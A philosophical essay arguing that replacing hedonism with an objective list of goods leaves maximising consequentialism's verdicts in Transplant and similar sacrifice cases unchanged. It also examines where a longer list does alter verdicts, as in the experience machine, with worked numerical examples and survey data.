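# Why a theory of well-being is not a theory of right action: objective lists under maximising consequentialism

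## Theories of well-being, theories of right action, and how consequentialism joins them

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. A theory of right action is an account of what people may, must and must not do, and why. Philosophers often treat the two together because utilitarianism, the best-known theory with both parts, links them by the rule that people must do whatever leaves people with the most well-being in total. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took well-being to consist of pleasure. Many later philosophers thought this too narrow and replaced pleasure with a list of several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Philosophers disagree about how much this substitution changes the rest of the theory, especially its support for sacrificing one person for several others.

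### What makes a life go well

As Heathwood puts it, the question about well-being is which things in themselves ultimately benefit or harm a person. "In themselves" rules out money, medicine and sleep, which benefit people only by leading to something else. Philosophers have given three kinds of answer.

Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure minus pain and nothing more. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* illustrates an implication of this view with an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. Since she never finds out, her life feels to her just as it would have if she had succeeded, and a hedonist must conclude that the failure in itself did not make her life worse. Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) generalises the point. The machine gives its user a lifetime of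 delightful experiences of friends, medals and prizes, none of them real, and most people think that such a life lacks something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes how hedonists can avoid this objection by counting only pleasure taken in things that are actually so, which the machine cannot supply.

For desire theorists, a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it. The sleuth wanted to find out what had happened, so on this view her failure does make her life go worse. The theory has trouble with wants that seem worthless even to the person who has them. Hooker's examples are people who want, for its own sake, a saucer of mud, or to count all the blades of grass along a street. Other wants rest on mistakes, like the wish to drink a glass of acid that one takes for beer. A desire theorist can count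 only informed desires, though it is unclear whether this restriction works without a prior view of what is worth wanting.

Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Derek Parfit named this family of theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hooker's list has five items: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He considers adding the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life, but leaves both off. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes six: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Hooker and Fletcher both include pleasure, friendship and achievement, but they disagree about whether being morally good benefits the person who is good. This disagreement matters for a theory of right action.

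Hooker uses a thought experiment to decide what belongs on the list. He imagines two possible lives for someone, as alike as possible except that one contains more of the candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. If the life with more of the good is better, he asks whether the good itself or something that accompanies it explains the difference. Because both lives belong to the same person, the test can show that knowledge benefits people, but it can't show whether one person may lose a good so that another can have it.

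Fletcher doubts that objective lists and hedonism differ in kind. Critics object that a list counts things as good for people regardless of their attitudes, but so does hedonism. Fletcher's example is an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If hedonism is true, any pleasure he feels is still good for him. Fletcher treats hedonism as a list with one item. He sees a deeper divide between enumerative theories, which specify what is good for people, and explanatory theories such as the desire theory, which specify why things are good for them. If he is right, a utilitarian who moves from pleasure alone to Fletcher's six goods has lengthened her list without adopting a new kind of theory.

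### Good for someone, a good outcome, and right

"Good for" relates a thing to a person, "good" here describes an outcome, and "right" describes an act. If a patient jumps a queue and gets the last dose of a drug, the dose is good for her. Whether her taking it makes the outcome better depends also on what the next person in the queue lost, and on anything else that affects how good an outcome is. Someone who is sure that the outcome is better, because this patient needed the drug more, can still hold that she acted wrongly in taking it.

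Fletcher notes that even if something would be good for you, it does not follow that others may foist it on you. He is replying to the charge that list theories are elitist or a threat to autonomy. A list, he answers, specifies only what contributes to well-being. What to do about people who do not care for the items on it is a separate question, and he takes every theory of well-being, including hedonism, to be neutral on it.

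A moral theory therefore needs further premises to get from claims about what benefits people to verdicts on acts. Welfarism connects benefits to outcomes by holding that how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. A consequentialist need not accept welfarism. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes perfectionists who think that certain states make a person's life good without adding to her welfare, and they can still tell people to bring about as much of that goodness as possible. The theory also needs a choice rule to get from the goodness of outcomes to verdicts on acts.

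### The four steps

Maximising act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. Its welfarist form is as follows.

1. **Outcome.** Each available act *a* leads to an outcome, *o(a)*.
2. **Well-being.** In each outcome *o*, each person *i* has some level of well-being, *wᵢ(o)*.
3. **Aggregation.** The levels combine into one ranking of outcomes. Classical utilitarians simply add them up: *W(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)*.
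4. **Choice rule.** Act *a* is right if and only if *W(o(a)) ≥ W(o(b))* for every available act *b*.

A theory of well-being determines *w*. For a hedonist, *wᵢ* is the pleasure in *i*'s life minus the pain. For Hooker it is some function of five quantities, which is hard to specify. Fletcher leaves open the relative importance of his own items, and some consequentialists think that certain values cannot be compared. But if a theorist can assign each person a level, she then adds the levels and applies the choice rule to the sums, without using the list again. Two theorists with quite different lists who assigned the same levels would therefore have to choose the same act.

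Although the list affects which act is right only through the ranking of outcomes, it can still change the verdict. Suppose that a friend of the sleuth discovers her mistake a month before she dies and has to decide whether to tell her, and that nobody else is affected. If he keeps quiet, she has 10 units of pleasure and none of knowledge; if he tells her, she has 2 of pleasure and 12 of knowledge (the numbers are invented). A hedonist compares 10 with 2, so the rule requires silence. Someone who counts units of knowledge and pleasure equally compares 10 with 14, so the rule requires telling her. The longer list reverses the verdict by changing which outcome is best, but the friend still follows the same rule of choosing the act with the higher total.

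The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classical utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. The claims can be sorted by the step they belong to.

| Step | Claims of classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Only actual consequences matter, not foreseen or intended ones. Only the consequences of the act itself matter, not those of its motive or of a general rule. |
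| Well-being | Only pleasure and pain matter. |
| Aggregation | The value of the whole is a function of the values of its parts. The total matters, not the average. Everyone's good counts. Equal benefits count equally, whoever gets them. The ranking is the same from the agent's standpoint as from an observer's. |
| Choice rule | Rightness depends only on consequences, only on their value, and only on which are best. |

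Of the eleven claims, an objective list would replace only part of one, hedonism. The encyclopedia defines hedonism as a claim about what makes *consequences* valuable, so it combines a theory of well-being (pleasure is all that benefits anyone) with welfarism (benefits to individuals are all that make an outcome good). An objective-list utilitarian rejects the view about pleasure but keeps welfarism and the other ten claims.

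### Sen's three components and Rawls's two

The economist Amartya Sen divides utilitarianism into three components, which Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes from *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities in it. Sum-ranking assesses those utilities only by their total. Consequentialism requires that the goodness of the resulting states of affairs ultimately determine every choice, whether of actions, institutions, motives or rules. Sen's wording of consequentialism does not mention choosing the *best* state of affairs, so the maximising rule has to be stated separately, as in the four steps above.

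Benicourt objects that Sen attacks a caricature, mainly because of what he means by "utility". Sen describes a modern utilitarianism, going back to Sidgwick, in which utility is the fulfilment of desire. Benicourt quotes Sidgwick amply to show that he instead understood the greatest happiness as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, and she seems to be right about this. But this dispute is about *w* and does not affect Sen's division into three components. The definition she quotes from Sidgwick, on which right conduct is whatever produces the greatest amount of happiness on the whole, contains all three: only happiness counts, it is assessed by its overall amount, and conduct is judged by that amount.

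Benicourt's other complaint concerns Sen's charge that utilitarians give no intrinsic importance to freedom and rights. She answers that Mill called all restraint, as restraint, an evil, and that exercising a freedom is a pleasure in itself, part of happiness as well as a cause of it. This counts freedom at the well-being step, as one pleasure among others. But Sen wanted rights to be able to change an evaluation directly, whatever their effect on utility, and Benicourt's reply does not allow for that.

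In "Justice as Fairness", the first chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), John Rawls adopts William Frankena's definition of teleological theories. They define the good independently of the right, and then define the right as that which maximises the good. By independence Rawls means that we can identify good things, and judge how good they are, without using any standard of right. The definition leaves open what the good consists of, and Rawls classifies teleological doctrines by how they specify it. Hedonism takes the good to be pleasure and perfectionism takes it to be the realisation of human excellence in the various forms of culture, but both are teleological in the same sense.

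The definition also excludes any theory that counts the fair distribution of goods as a further good and then tells people to produce the most good overall. Rawls thinks such a theory is no longer teleological in the classical sense, because distribution already falls under the concept of right. This affects what can go on an objective list. Pleasure, friendship and knowledge seem to qualify, but virtue, which Fletcher includes, may not if nobody can tell who is virtuous without first knowing which acts are right.

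Rawls takes the classical utilitarian good to be the satisfaction of rational desire, and names Sidgwick as perhaps the doctrine's clearest exponent, so Benicourt's correction applies to him as well as to Sen. The correction does not affect the definition of teleology, which holds whatever the good turns out to be. It also does not affect Rawls's own objection to utilitarians, which concerns aggregation. He objects that they extend to a whole society the way one person weighs her losses today against her gains tomorrow. A utilitarian could answer every objection to hedonism by adopting an objective list, however rich, and still not have answered Rawls's.

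### Ideal utilitarianism

Philosophers first replaced hedonism with a richer account of the good, while keeping the rule that right acts produce the most good, more than a century ago. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), counted beauty and knowledge as good in addition to pleasure. Hastings Rashdall, in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), gave a high place to virtue and named this combination "ideal utilitarianism". He concluded from the rule that some people's good may have to give way to the higher goods of others. W. D. Ross, who held a similar plural list of goods, later rejected the rule.

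Moore is an imperfect precedent for objective-list utilitarians, since some of the things he counts as good are not good *for* anyone. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees has given up welfarism as well as hedonism. Moore also gave up simple addition. By his principle of organic unity, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a world with a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. Moore thus rejected hedonism, welfarism and simple addition, but still held that one ought to do whatever has the best results.

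### What philosophers combine

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers about both kinds of theory. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 53% of the 967 who answered the question on well-being accepted or leaned toward an objective list, against 19% for desire satisfaction and 13% for hedonism or a similar view. Of the 1,741 who answered the question on normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Counting only those who endorsed a single answer gives 50% for objective lists and 21% for consequentialism.

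These shares suggest that many philosophers favour an objective list without favouring consequentialism. Assume that consequentialists were about as common among the 967 as in the larger group. Then even if every one of them favoured an objective list, at least 22 of the 53 percentage points, or about two-fifths of those who favour lists, would be philosophers who do not favour consequentialism. The shares do not show how many consequentialists accept a list, because all 31% could in principle be among the 47% who did not endorse one. Finding out would require the correlation between the two answers, which the headline figures do not include.

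The survey also asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below. 22% would push him and 56% would not. About half the profession favours objective lists, but only a minority accepts the verdict that maximising seems to require. This doesn't show that the verdict is wrong, and some consequentialists readily accept it.

### The claim

The claim is that replacing pleasure with an objective list changes what a maximising consequentialist counts but not the rule that requires her to sacrifice one person for several. The standard case is Transplant, in which a doctor can save five patients only by killing one healthy person, Chuck, for his organs. If the claim is true, a doctor who counts friendship, knowledge and autonomy should reach the same verdict on killing Chuck as a doctor who counts only pleasure, provided that the five together stand to lose more than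 he does.

A serious argument on the other side starts from pluralism about value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with solving many of the problems of hedonistic utilitarianism. For example, someone who thinks false belief is bad in itself can explain why people ought not to lie without good reason, even when the lie hurts nobody. A defender of lists may hope to do the same for Chuck, by finding a good whose loss makes killing him the worse outcome. The hardest part of the question is whether any good can do that without bringing in a standard of right under another name.

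## How the maximising rule reaches the Transplant verdict on any list

### The case

Transplant descends from two hospital examples in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In the first, a patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to survive, but five others arrive who could each survive on a fifth of that dose. Foot thinks doctors should save the five and let the one die. She then supposes that doctors could save several dangerously ill people only by killing someone for spare parts or to make a serum from his body. Most people who accept the choice about the drug reject the killing, and Foot asks why, since one person dies and several live either way.

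In 1976, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked why Edward, a train driver, may turn his trolley to save five people when David, a surgeon, may not cut up his "healthy specimen" to save five. Lillehammer quotes the question in the collection *The Trolley Problem*. Thomson's own article *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gives a fuller version of the surgeon's case. A surgeon whose transplants always take has five patients who will die today. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A young man, called Chuck in later versions, comes in for his yearly check-up and has the right blood type. The surgeon asks him, and he apologises but refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate, but that a driver may turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one, although each choice produces "a net saving of four lives".

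Readers tend to think of ways the operation could go wrong, so philosophers add stipulations to exclude them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the recipients will emerge healthy, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch or punish the doctor, and she knows all this to a high degree of probability. Suppose also that all six people have equally good lives ahead of them and that the choice affects nobody else. A maximising act consequentialist then has only six lives to compare. Chuck's refusal matters to the consequentialist only if overriding it makes the outcome worse.

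### Why the contents of the list cancel

Let *L* be the well-being in one person's remaining life. For a hedonist doctor, suppose that each of the six will have 40 units of pleasure if they live and none if they die. For a doctor with a longer list, suppose that each who lives will have 25 units of pleasure, 10 of knowledge and 15 of friendship.

| What each remaining life contains | *L* | Total if she kills Chuck | Total if she refrains | Difference |
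|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pleasure | 40 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 25 pleasure, 10 knowledge, 15 friendship | 50 | 250 | 50 | 200 |

Killing leaves a total of 5*L* and refraining leaves *L*, so the total is higher by 4*L* if the doctor kills, whenever *L* is above zero. The difference is larger for the longer list, but this has no significance because the two doctors measure different things. The difference is positive on both lists, which is enough for the rule of choosing the act with the higher total to select killing.

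The result also holds if the value of a life isn't simply the sum of the goods in it. Knowledge might be worth more to a person who has friends to share it with, or a life without any friendship might be barely worth living whatever else it contains. However the goods combine, the six people's futures have equal value because they contain the same goods, and five such futures are together worth more than one.

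Adding a good to the list changes the value of all six lives. Adding autonomy, as Hooker does, widens the gap between the two totals. A doctor might add it because Chuck would lose decades of running his own life, but so would each of the five patients. Friendship widens the gap further if we drop the assumption that the choice affects nobody else. If each death deprives the dead person's friends of *f* units in all, killing Chuck produces 4(*L* + *f*) more units than letting the patients die.

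A good could change the result of this calculation only if Chuck's death took it away and the patients' deaths did not. Since Chuck and the patients would lose the same future, the difference would have to come from how he dies. Some consequentialists count a killing as worse than another death. Without such an addition, listing more of what makes Chuck's life valuable gives the doctor equally strong reasons to save the others.

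### Reaching the verdict without adding up lives

Rawls objected to weighing different people's gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. John Taurek denied that the numbers should count and refused to compare the combined value of the many with the value of the one. Someone who shares either worry might accept everything in the table but reject adding one person's 50 to another's. But Frances Kamm proposed an argument for the same ranking that uses no totals, and Iwao Hirose restated it as a comparison of three outcomes. Gustafsson defends it in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* as "the Argument for Best Outcomes". He discusses rescues, in which nobody kills anyone, but the argument also applies to Transplant if the way Chuck dies doesn't affect how good the outcome is.

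Call the five patients Ann, Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve. Imagine a third outcome besides the two that the doctor can bring about, in which Ann is the only survivor instead of Chuck. It doesn't matter that the doctor can't bring it about. Assume too that all six have had equally good lives so far, so that Ann and Chuck swap places exactly.

| Outcome | Chuck | Ann | Ben | Cass | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
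| Refrain | lives | dies | dies | dies | dies | dies |
| Swap | dies | lives | dies | dies | dies | dies |
| Kill | dies | lives | lives | lives | lives | lives |

The argument runs as follows.

1. Refrain and Swap are equally good. This follows from anonymity, the condition that swapping which person has which life leaves an outcome equally good.
2. Kill is better than Swap. This follows from the Pareto principle, on which an outcome that is better for some people and worse for none is better. Kill is better for Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve. Ann lives in both outcomes and Chuck dies in both.
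3. So Kill is better than Refrain. This follows by transitivity: whatever is better than one of two equally good outcomes is better than the other.
4. The doctor must bring about the best outcome she can.
5. So she must kill Chuck.

The theory of well-being contributes very little to this argument. It has to imply that the lives ahead are worth living, since otherwise survival would not benefit Ben and the others. It also has to imply that the six are equal, in that their futures are equally good and Chuck would be no worse off killed by the doctor than dead of organ failure. A hedonist can accept all this, and so can someone with Hooker's list or Fletcher's. Anonymity, Pareto and transitivity are principles for ranking outcomes. Applying Pareto to two outcomes when only one contains a killing also assumes, with welfarism, that the killing matters only through its effect on people's well-being.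 Step 4 is the choice rule, and the doctor's having only two options, with no further effects, is a fact about the case.

Hooker's and Fletcher's lists do not give exact weights, so it is hard to see how list theorists in particular could arrive at a figure such as *L* = 50. The three-outcome argument does not need one, because the six futures match on every good. It requires only the judgements that two people are equally well off and that someone is better off alive.

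Gustafsson holds that critics of aggregation have no grounds for objecting to the argument. He counts a justification as aggregative only if it ultimately rests on a comparison involving the combined well-being or claims of several people. Here Chuck's loss balances Ann's gain, and the Pareto step compares each person only with herself. The argument still combines six people's well-being into a single ranking, but it never weighs a group's total against an individual's. Gustafsson also replies to the objection, associated with Rawls, that a benefit to one person cannot compensate for a loss to another. Chuck loses his life without compensation in the move from Refrain to Swap, but Ann loses hers in the move back, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either outcome. Gustafsson adds that Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst off, also satisfies anonymity.

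A version of that priority yields the same ranking as utilitarian addition. It ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares in each, then by the second worst-off if there is no difference, and so on. The worst-off person is dead in both Kill and Refrain. The second worst-off is alive in Kill and dead in Refrain, so Kill is better. A doctor who gave up sums in favour of this concern for the worst off would therefore still have to kill Chuck if she had to choose the best outcome.

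Anonymity is the most contestable ranking principle because it requires more than impartiality. Gustafsson acknowledges that it would be no less impartial to hold that Refrain and Swap are incomparable in value. Step 3 would then fail, since an outcome can be better than Swap without being better than something incomparable with Swap. Muñoz (2024) makes a similar point in *Each Counts for One* using voting rules. Exchanging two voters' preferences never changes the result under either majority rule or a unanimity rule, but under unanimity a large group cannot outvote even one opponent. Both rules treat voters as equals, so equality alone cannot show that more people count for more. Muñoz concludes that Kamm's argument relies on the assumption that equal lives are interchangeable, which those who deny that numbers count reject. Their objection is about how to rank outcomes, and a hedonist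 can raise it just as someone with a list of six goods can.

### Unequal stakes and the innocent man

The six people might not have equal futures. Suppose that Chuck and each of the five patients have 40 units of pleasure ahead, but that Chuck alone also has close friends and important research, worth another 180 units. The hedonist doctor still has to kill him, since the patients' 200 units exceed his 40. The doctor with the longer list has to let him live, since she counts 220 units for him. The longer list reverses the verdict here, but if there were a sixth patient with 40 units ahead, the patients' total would be 240 and she would have to kill him too.

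This holds for any figures. If Chuck loses *c* by being killed and each of *n* other people gains *g*, killing him produces the greater total well-being once *n* is greater than *c* divided by *g*. A richer list can make *c* enormous, and *g* can be as small as one likes provided that it is fixed and above zero, but some number of beneficiaries will still be enough. The list protects Chuck only up to that number, and it would not protect him at all if he were the one without friends.

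Anonymity and Pareto alone cannot establish this. Gustafsson's example, with names added, is a choice between (4, 0, 0), where Chuck has 4 units and Ann and Ben have none, and (0, 3, 3), where Chuck has none and Ann and Ben have 3 each. Utilitarians prefer (0, 3, 3). But a ranking of outcomes by how well off the best-off person is, breaking ties by the next best-off, also satisfies anonymity, Pareto and transitivity, and it puts (4, 0, 0) first.

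Gustafsson fills the gap with a principle he calls Supervenience on Individual Stakes. If each person's gain or loss is the same in two pairs of outcomes, and the outcomes in one pair are equally good, then so are those in the other. Using this principle, one can get from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 3) in three moves.

- (4, 0, 0) is as good as (1, 3, 0). Chuck loses 3 and Ann gains 3, just as they would between (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and those two are equally good by anonymity.
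- (1, 3, 0) is as good as (0, 3, 1). Chuck loses 1 and Ben gains 1, just as they would between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 3, 1), because it is better for Ben and worse for nobody.

So (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0). Chuck's 4 units have passed to Ann and Ben without any change in value, and Ben has gained 2 more. By repeating such moves, Gustafsson can justify any ranking that a utilitarian reaches by comparing totals. The extension requires more of a theory of well-being than the argument about equal lives did, because the theory must now include a measure of how large one person's loss is compared with another's gain. A list theorist who has no such measure cannot use the extension, but neither can a hedonist who cannot compare two people's pleasures.

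In H. J. McCloskey's case against utilitarianism, a sheriff can prevent a riot by framing an innocent man. Foot discusses a similar case, in which rioters demand a culprit for a crime and threaten bloody revenge on part of the community, and a judge can stop them only by having an innocent person executed. When she compares it with the case of a runaway tram, she gives the mob five hostages, so that the exchange is again one life for five. With equal lives the execution wins by 4*L*, and one can repeat the three-outcome argument with the hostages in the patients' places. Foot also imagines a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. People are still horrified, which suggests that they object to more than the corruption of justice and the great harm it could do in the long run.

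The sheriff's case also shows how small the individual benefits can be. Suppose that the mob intends to beat its victims, not kill them, and that each victim would lose 2 units of well-being, while the innocent man would lose 50. Once there are 26 potential victims, the rule requires the sheriff to frame him. Now suppose that the sheriff adopts Fletcher's list, which includes self-respect, and that the humiliation raises each victim's loss to 5 units while the innocent man's loss stays the same. Then 11 victims are enough, so counting more of what people can lose has made his execution easier to justify.

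### Replies that keep the rule

Most consequentialists who want to resist or soften these verdicts have begun by questioning the cases rather than the rule. In any real hospital, somebody might find out. If people learned that doctors sometimes kill patients for their organs, many would stay away, and some would die of treatable illnesses. Suppose that a scandal would cause *s* such deaths and that the chance of a scandal is *p*. Then killing Chuck saves a net four lives and loses *p* × *s* lives on average. If *s* is 100, killing him has the better expected result only if *p* is below 4%. The hedonist gets that figure by comparing 160 with 4,000*p*, and the list theorist by comparing 200 with 5,000*p*. *L* cancels from both sides as long as all the lives at stake are equally good.

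Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism*, relies partly on this reply. A reader objects in the comments that if patients' trust rests on a belief that doctors must never harvest their organs, a consequentialist should welcome the end of that trust and hope for a hospital system that shares organs more efficiently. Chappell answers that few people would be self-sacrificing enough to visit a hospital that might take their organs without warning. He means that people would die from avoiding medical care, whatever they thought about the morality of transplants. The reply is sound, but it makes no difference once secrecy is certain, because *p* is then zero.

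A real doctor never has the certainty that an example can stipulate. If each transplant succeeds with probability *q*, killing Chuck has the better expected total only when 5*q* − 1 − *ps* is above zero. With a 90% success rate and 100 deaths from a scandal, the chance of discovery has to be below 3.5%. The doctor also has to allow for her own errors, because people who become convinced that a murder would be for the best are usually mistaken. Reaching that conclusion therefore gives her a reason to doubt it. Chappell holds that a doctor who went ahead would be morally reckless, even if by luck everything turned out well. This reply replaces actual outcomes with expected ones, but the doctor must still choose the act with the highest total. *L* is again absent from the condition, so it makes no difference whether she is protecting pleasure or friendship.

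Foot had already considered whether uncertainty could explain the difference between her cases. A tram driver can hope that the man on the track will find a foothold and survive, whereas the judge has to make sure that his victim dies. She agrees that this matters in practice, but thinks that outcomes in medicine are sometimes so certain that it would be a quibble to speak of a "probable outcome". Chappell accepts the corresponding point about Transplant. He thinks that if the doctor had completely reliable testimony that the killing would save the most innocent lives and have no unintended long-run effects, she could no longer be accused of recklessness and should go ahead.

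Two-level theories separate the standard that makes acts right from the method people should use to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the standard to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. It cites R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) in connection with the view that most people should usually follow their moral intuitions, because doing so leads to the best results in the circumstances they are likely to meet. A doctor who would never consider killing a patient will do more good over her career than one who looks for cases where killing would do more good, since the second doctor will sooner or later misjudge a case. If one such mistake caused a scandal with 100 deaths, she would need more than 25 successful killings, each saving a net four lives, to come out ahead. The comparison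 is made in lives, so a hedonist and a list theorist have the same reason to want doctors who refuse to kill.

The two-level reply explains why a good doctor would refuse and why consequentialists should be glad of it, but it does not make her refusal right in Transplant as stipulated. By the maximising standard, she acts wrongly despite having the best character available, and nobody should blame her for it. Some philosophers object that a standard has no use if people should ignore it when they decide. Consequentialists answer that it still helps people choose among methods of deciding and revise them as circumstances change. Similarly, an investor who cares only about total return may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

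If good people have a firm aversion to killing, we should expect killing Chuck to seem wrong even where it would do the most good. The debunking reply therefore treats the intuition as unreliable evidence. The encyclopedia cites Timothy Sprigge (1965) for the view that moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and deserve little trust in such an unrealistic one. Chappell adds that the harm to Chuck is salient while the patients' deaths seem part of the background, and he recommends vividly imagining the five lives and guarding against status quo bias. The reply weakens an objection to the verdict but gives no reason to accept the verdict itself. That reason would have to come from something like the three-outcome argument, and the appeal of anonymity and Pareto also depends on intuitions, though about general principles rather than a gruesome case.

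List theorists can make this reply as well as hedonists, but it may raise a problem for them that hedonists don't face. Many of them gave up hedonism partly because of Nozick's experience machine, and a lifetime in the machine is at least as far from normal as a secret organ theft. Someone who distrusts intuitions about abnormal cases would have to discount the intuition about the machine too. She could rely instead on Hooker's sleuth, whose false belief is an ordinary misfortune. Or she could say that intuitions about killing are a special case, because people do well to hold a rule against it more rigidly than its purpose requires. Either answer seems reasonable.

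The remaining option is to accept the verdict. Chappell calls it "a bitter pill to swallow" and says that on reflection he has no trouble endorsing the killing in this very unusual situation. Others who accept it add that rival theories fare no better. The concession is narrow, since it covers only cases in which secrecy, success and the absence of any alternative are practically certain, and it is compatible with teaching every real doctor never to do such a thing. But accepting the verdict still means conceding that the act would be right, and even required. The concession is the same whether the five lives are valuable for their pleasures or for their friendships and discoveries.

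### The moral murderer

Several of these replies depend on the strangeness of Transplant, and Rivera López (2012) tries to construct a less strange case in *The Moral Murderer*. He agrees that Transplant and the case of the judge are ineffective against consequentialists, because they make unrealistic assumptions and the acts in them would undermine valuable institutions. In his own example, a man called Tom should commit a murder in order to be sentenced to death.

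Chappell's case starts from research suggesting that each execution deters enough murders to save 18 lives. Tom is a poor man in Oklahoma, where a sufficiently heinous murder would give him a high chance of execution. If that chance is *e*, he can expect to save 18*e* lives. Even if a prison sentence would be as bad for him as death, the loss is equivalent to two lives, his victim's and his own, so the murder produces a better expected total than doing nothing once *e* is above one in nine, or about 11%. As in Transplant, this assumes the lives are equal in value, and a hedonist and a list theorist arrive at the same figure.

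The factual premise is doubtful. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the studies that found a large deterrent effect "highly suspect". But Rivera López needs only a world much like the actual one, in which the effect is real and widely known. Appealing to lost trust fails in that world, because Tom's execution strengthens the institution that prevents murders. Appealing to fallibility is weaker than it was for the doctor, since Tom relies on public evidence rather than a private guess that he won't be caught.

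A two-level theorist can still reply that the deterrent works only if courts and the public go on condemning people like Tom, so the most useful public morality would have to condemn an act that may be right by the maximising standard. Debunking also still works to some extent. One of Chappell's readers points out that people who consider the case probably do not believe that an execution saves 18 lives, even though the example stipulates it. Chappell agrees that what matters is how plausible the assumption seems to them, and thinks this significantly weakens the objection.

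Chappell's main reply applies the maximising rule. A man willing to die for strangers could surely help them more in some other way, and that would make the murder wrong. Rivera López answers that Tom still does more good than most people, so a consequentialist must consider him less blameworthy than the average person. Chappell doubts the comparison, because ordinary people do a great deal of good by working and raising children, and execution ends whatever good Tom would have done. He allows that the case is stronger if Tom is terminally ill. He accepts that the murder could be worthwhile if it really would do the most good, as he also accepts about the killing in Transplant.

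He also evaluates the agent separately from the act. Most people who neglect distant strangers are not malicious. Someone who would rather save lives by murder than save as many by giving to charity wants to kill, and may deserve more blame than those who neglect strangers, even though his act does more good than their neglect. A hedonist can say this as easily as a philosopher who puts virtue on her list, because blaming Tom for his malice does not require thinking that malice makes his own life worse.

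## What changing the list does change: objections answered, and new grounds for coercion and sacrifice

A longer list makes no difference in Transplant because Chuck and the patients would all lose the same goods. In many other objections to utilitarianism, people gain one kind of good and lose another. A maximising consequentialist who counts knowledge and friendship may rank the outcomes differently from a hedonist, and she avoids some of the objections. But she also has to do things a hedonist would not, such as forcing company on people who prefer to be alone.

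### The experience machine

Nozick used the experience machine to question what makes a single life good. It becomes an objection to a moral theory when someone chooses for other people. Suppose an official can connect all the residents of a town to machines for life, the machines need no upkeep, and nobody elsewhere would gain or lose. An ordinary life in the town contains 25 units of pleasure, 10 of knowledge and 15 of friendship. A life on the machine contains 45 units of pleasure and nothing else. A hedonist official has to connect everyone, including those who object, because 45 is more than 25. If the official also counts knowledge and friendship, an ordinary life totals 50 and the official has to leave the residents alone.

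The objection is weaker when a hedonistic utilitarian is deciding only whether to connect herself to an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that she could do more good by staying outside and persuading at least two other people to connect.

The longer list stops protecting the residents once the machine offers more than 50 units of pleasure. Some objective theories would protect them however much pleasure it offered. Scarre's *Utilitarianism* describes one from David Brink, on which a valuable life consists in certain traits of character, capacities and relationships, regardless of how much pleasure it contains. Brink does not believe that any amount of pleasant experience could be enough to make a life worth living. His theory departs further from hedonism than Hooker's or Fletcher's.

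All this assumes that people are right to prefer reality, and experiments have made that less certain. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) had already reversed the choice by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives on a machine by mistake and could now disconnect. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, reality was chosen by 54% of those told nothing about their real lives, 13% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

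De Brigard concluded that people favour the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the 13% without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. A list theorist could easily prefer the machine to a prison, where she would have little autonomy and few friends. The Monaco result is more of a problem for her, because a life there would offer real friends and achievements as well as comfort. But it doesn't clearly support hedonism, since someone who cared only about pleasure might also have moved to Monaco.

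The study was small, with 24 students in each group, so 54% and 50% differ by one person. Basil Smith criticised it for its small sample and for treating relationships differently from Nozick's scenario. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she thought she knew, which gives her a reason to stay even if she cares deeply about reality. Weijers accepts that this difference from Nozick's scenario may exaggerate the effect, but thinks the results would still show some bias toward the status quo. To reduce the bias, he asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life on a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

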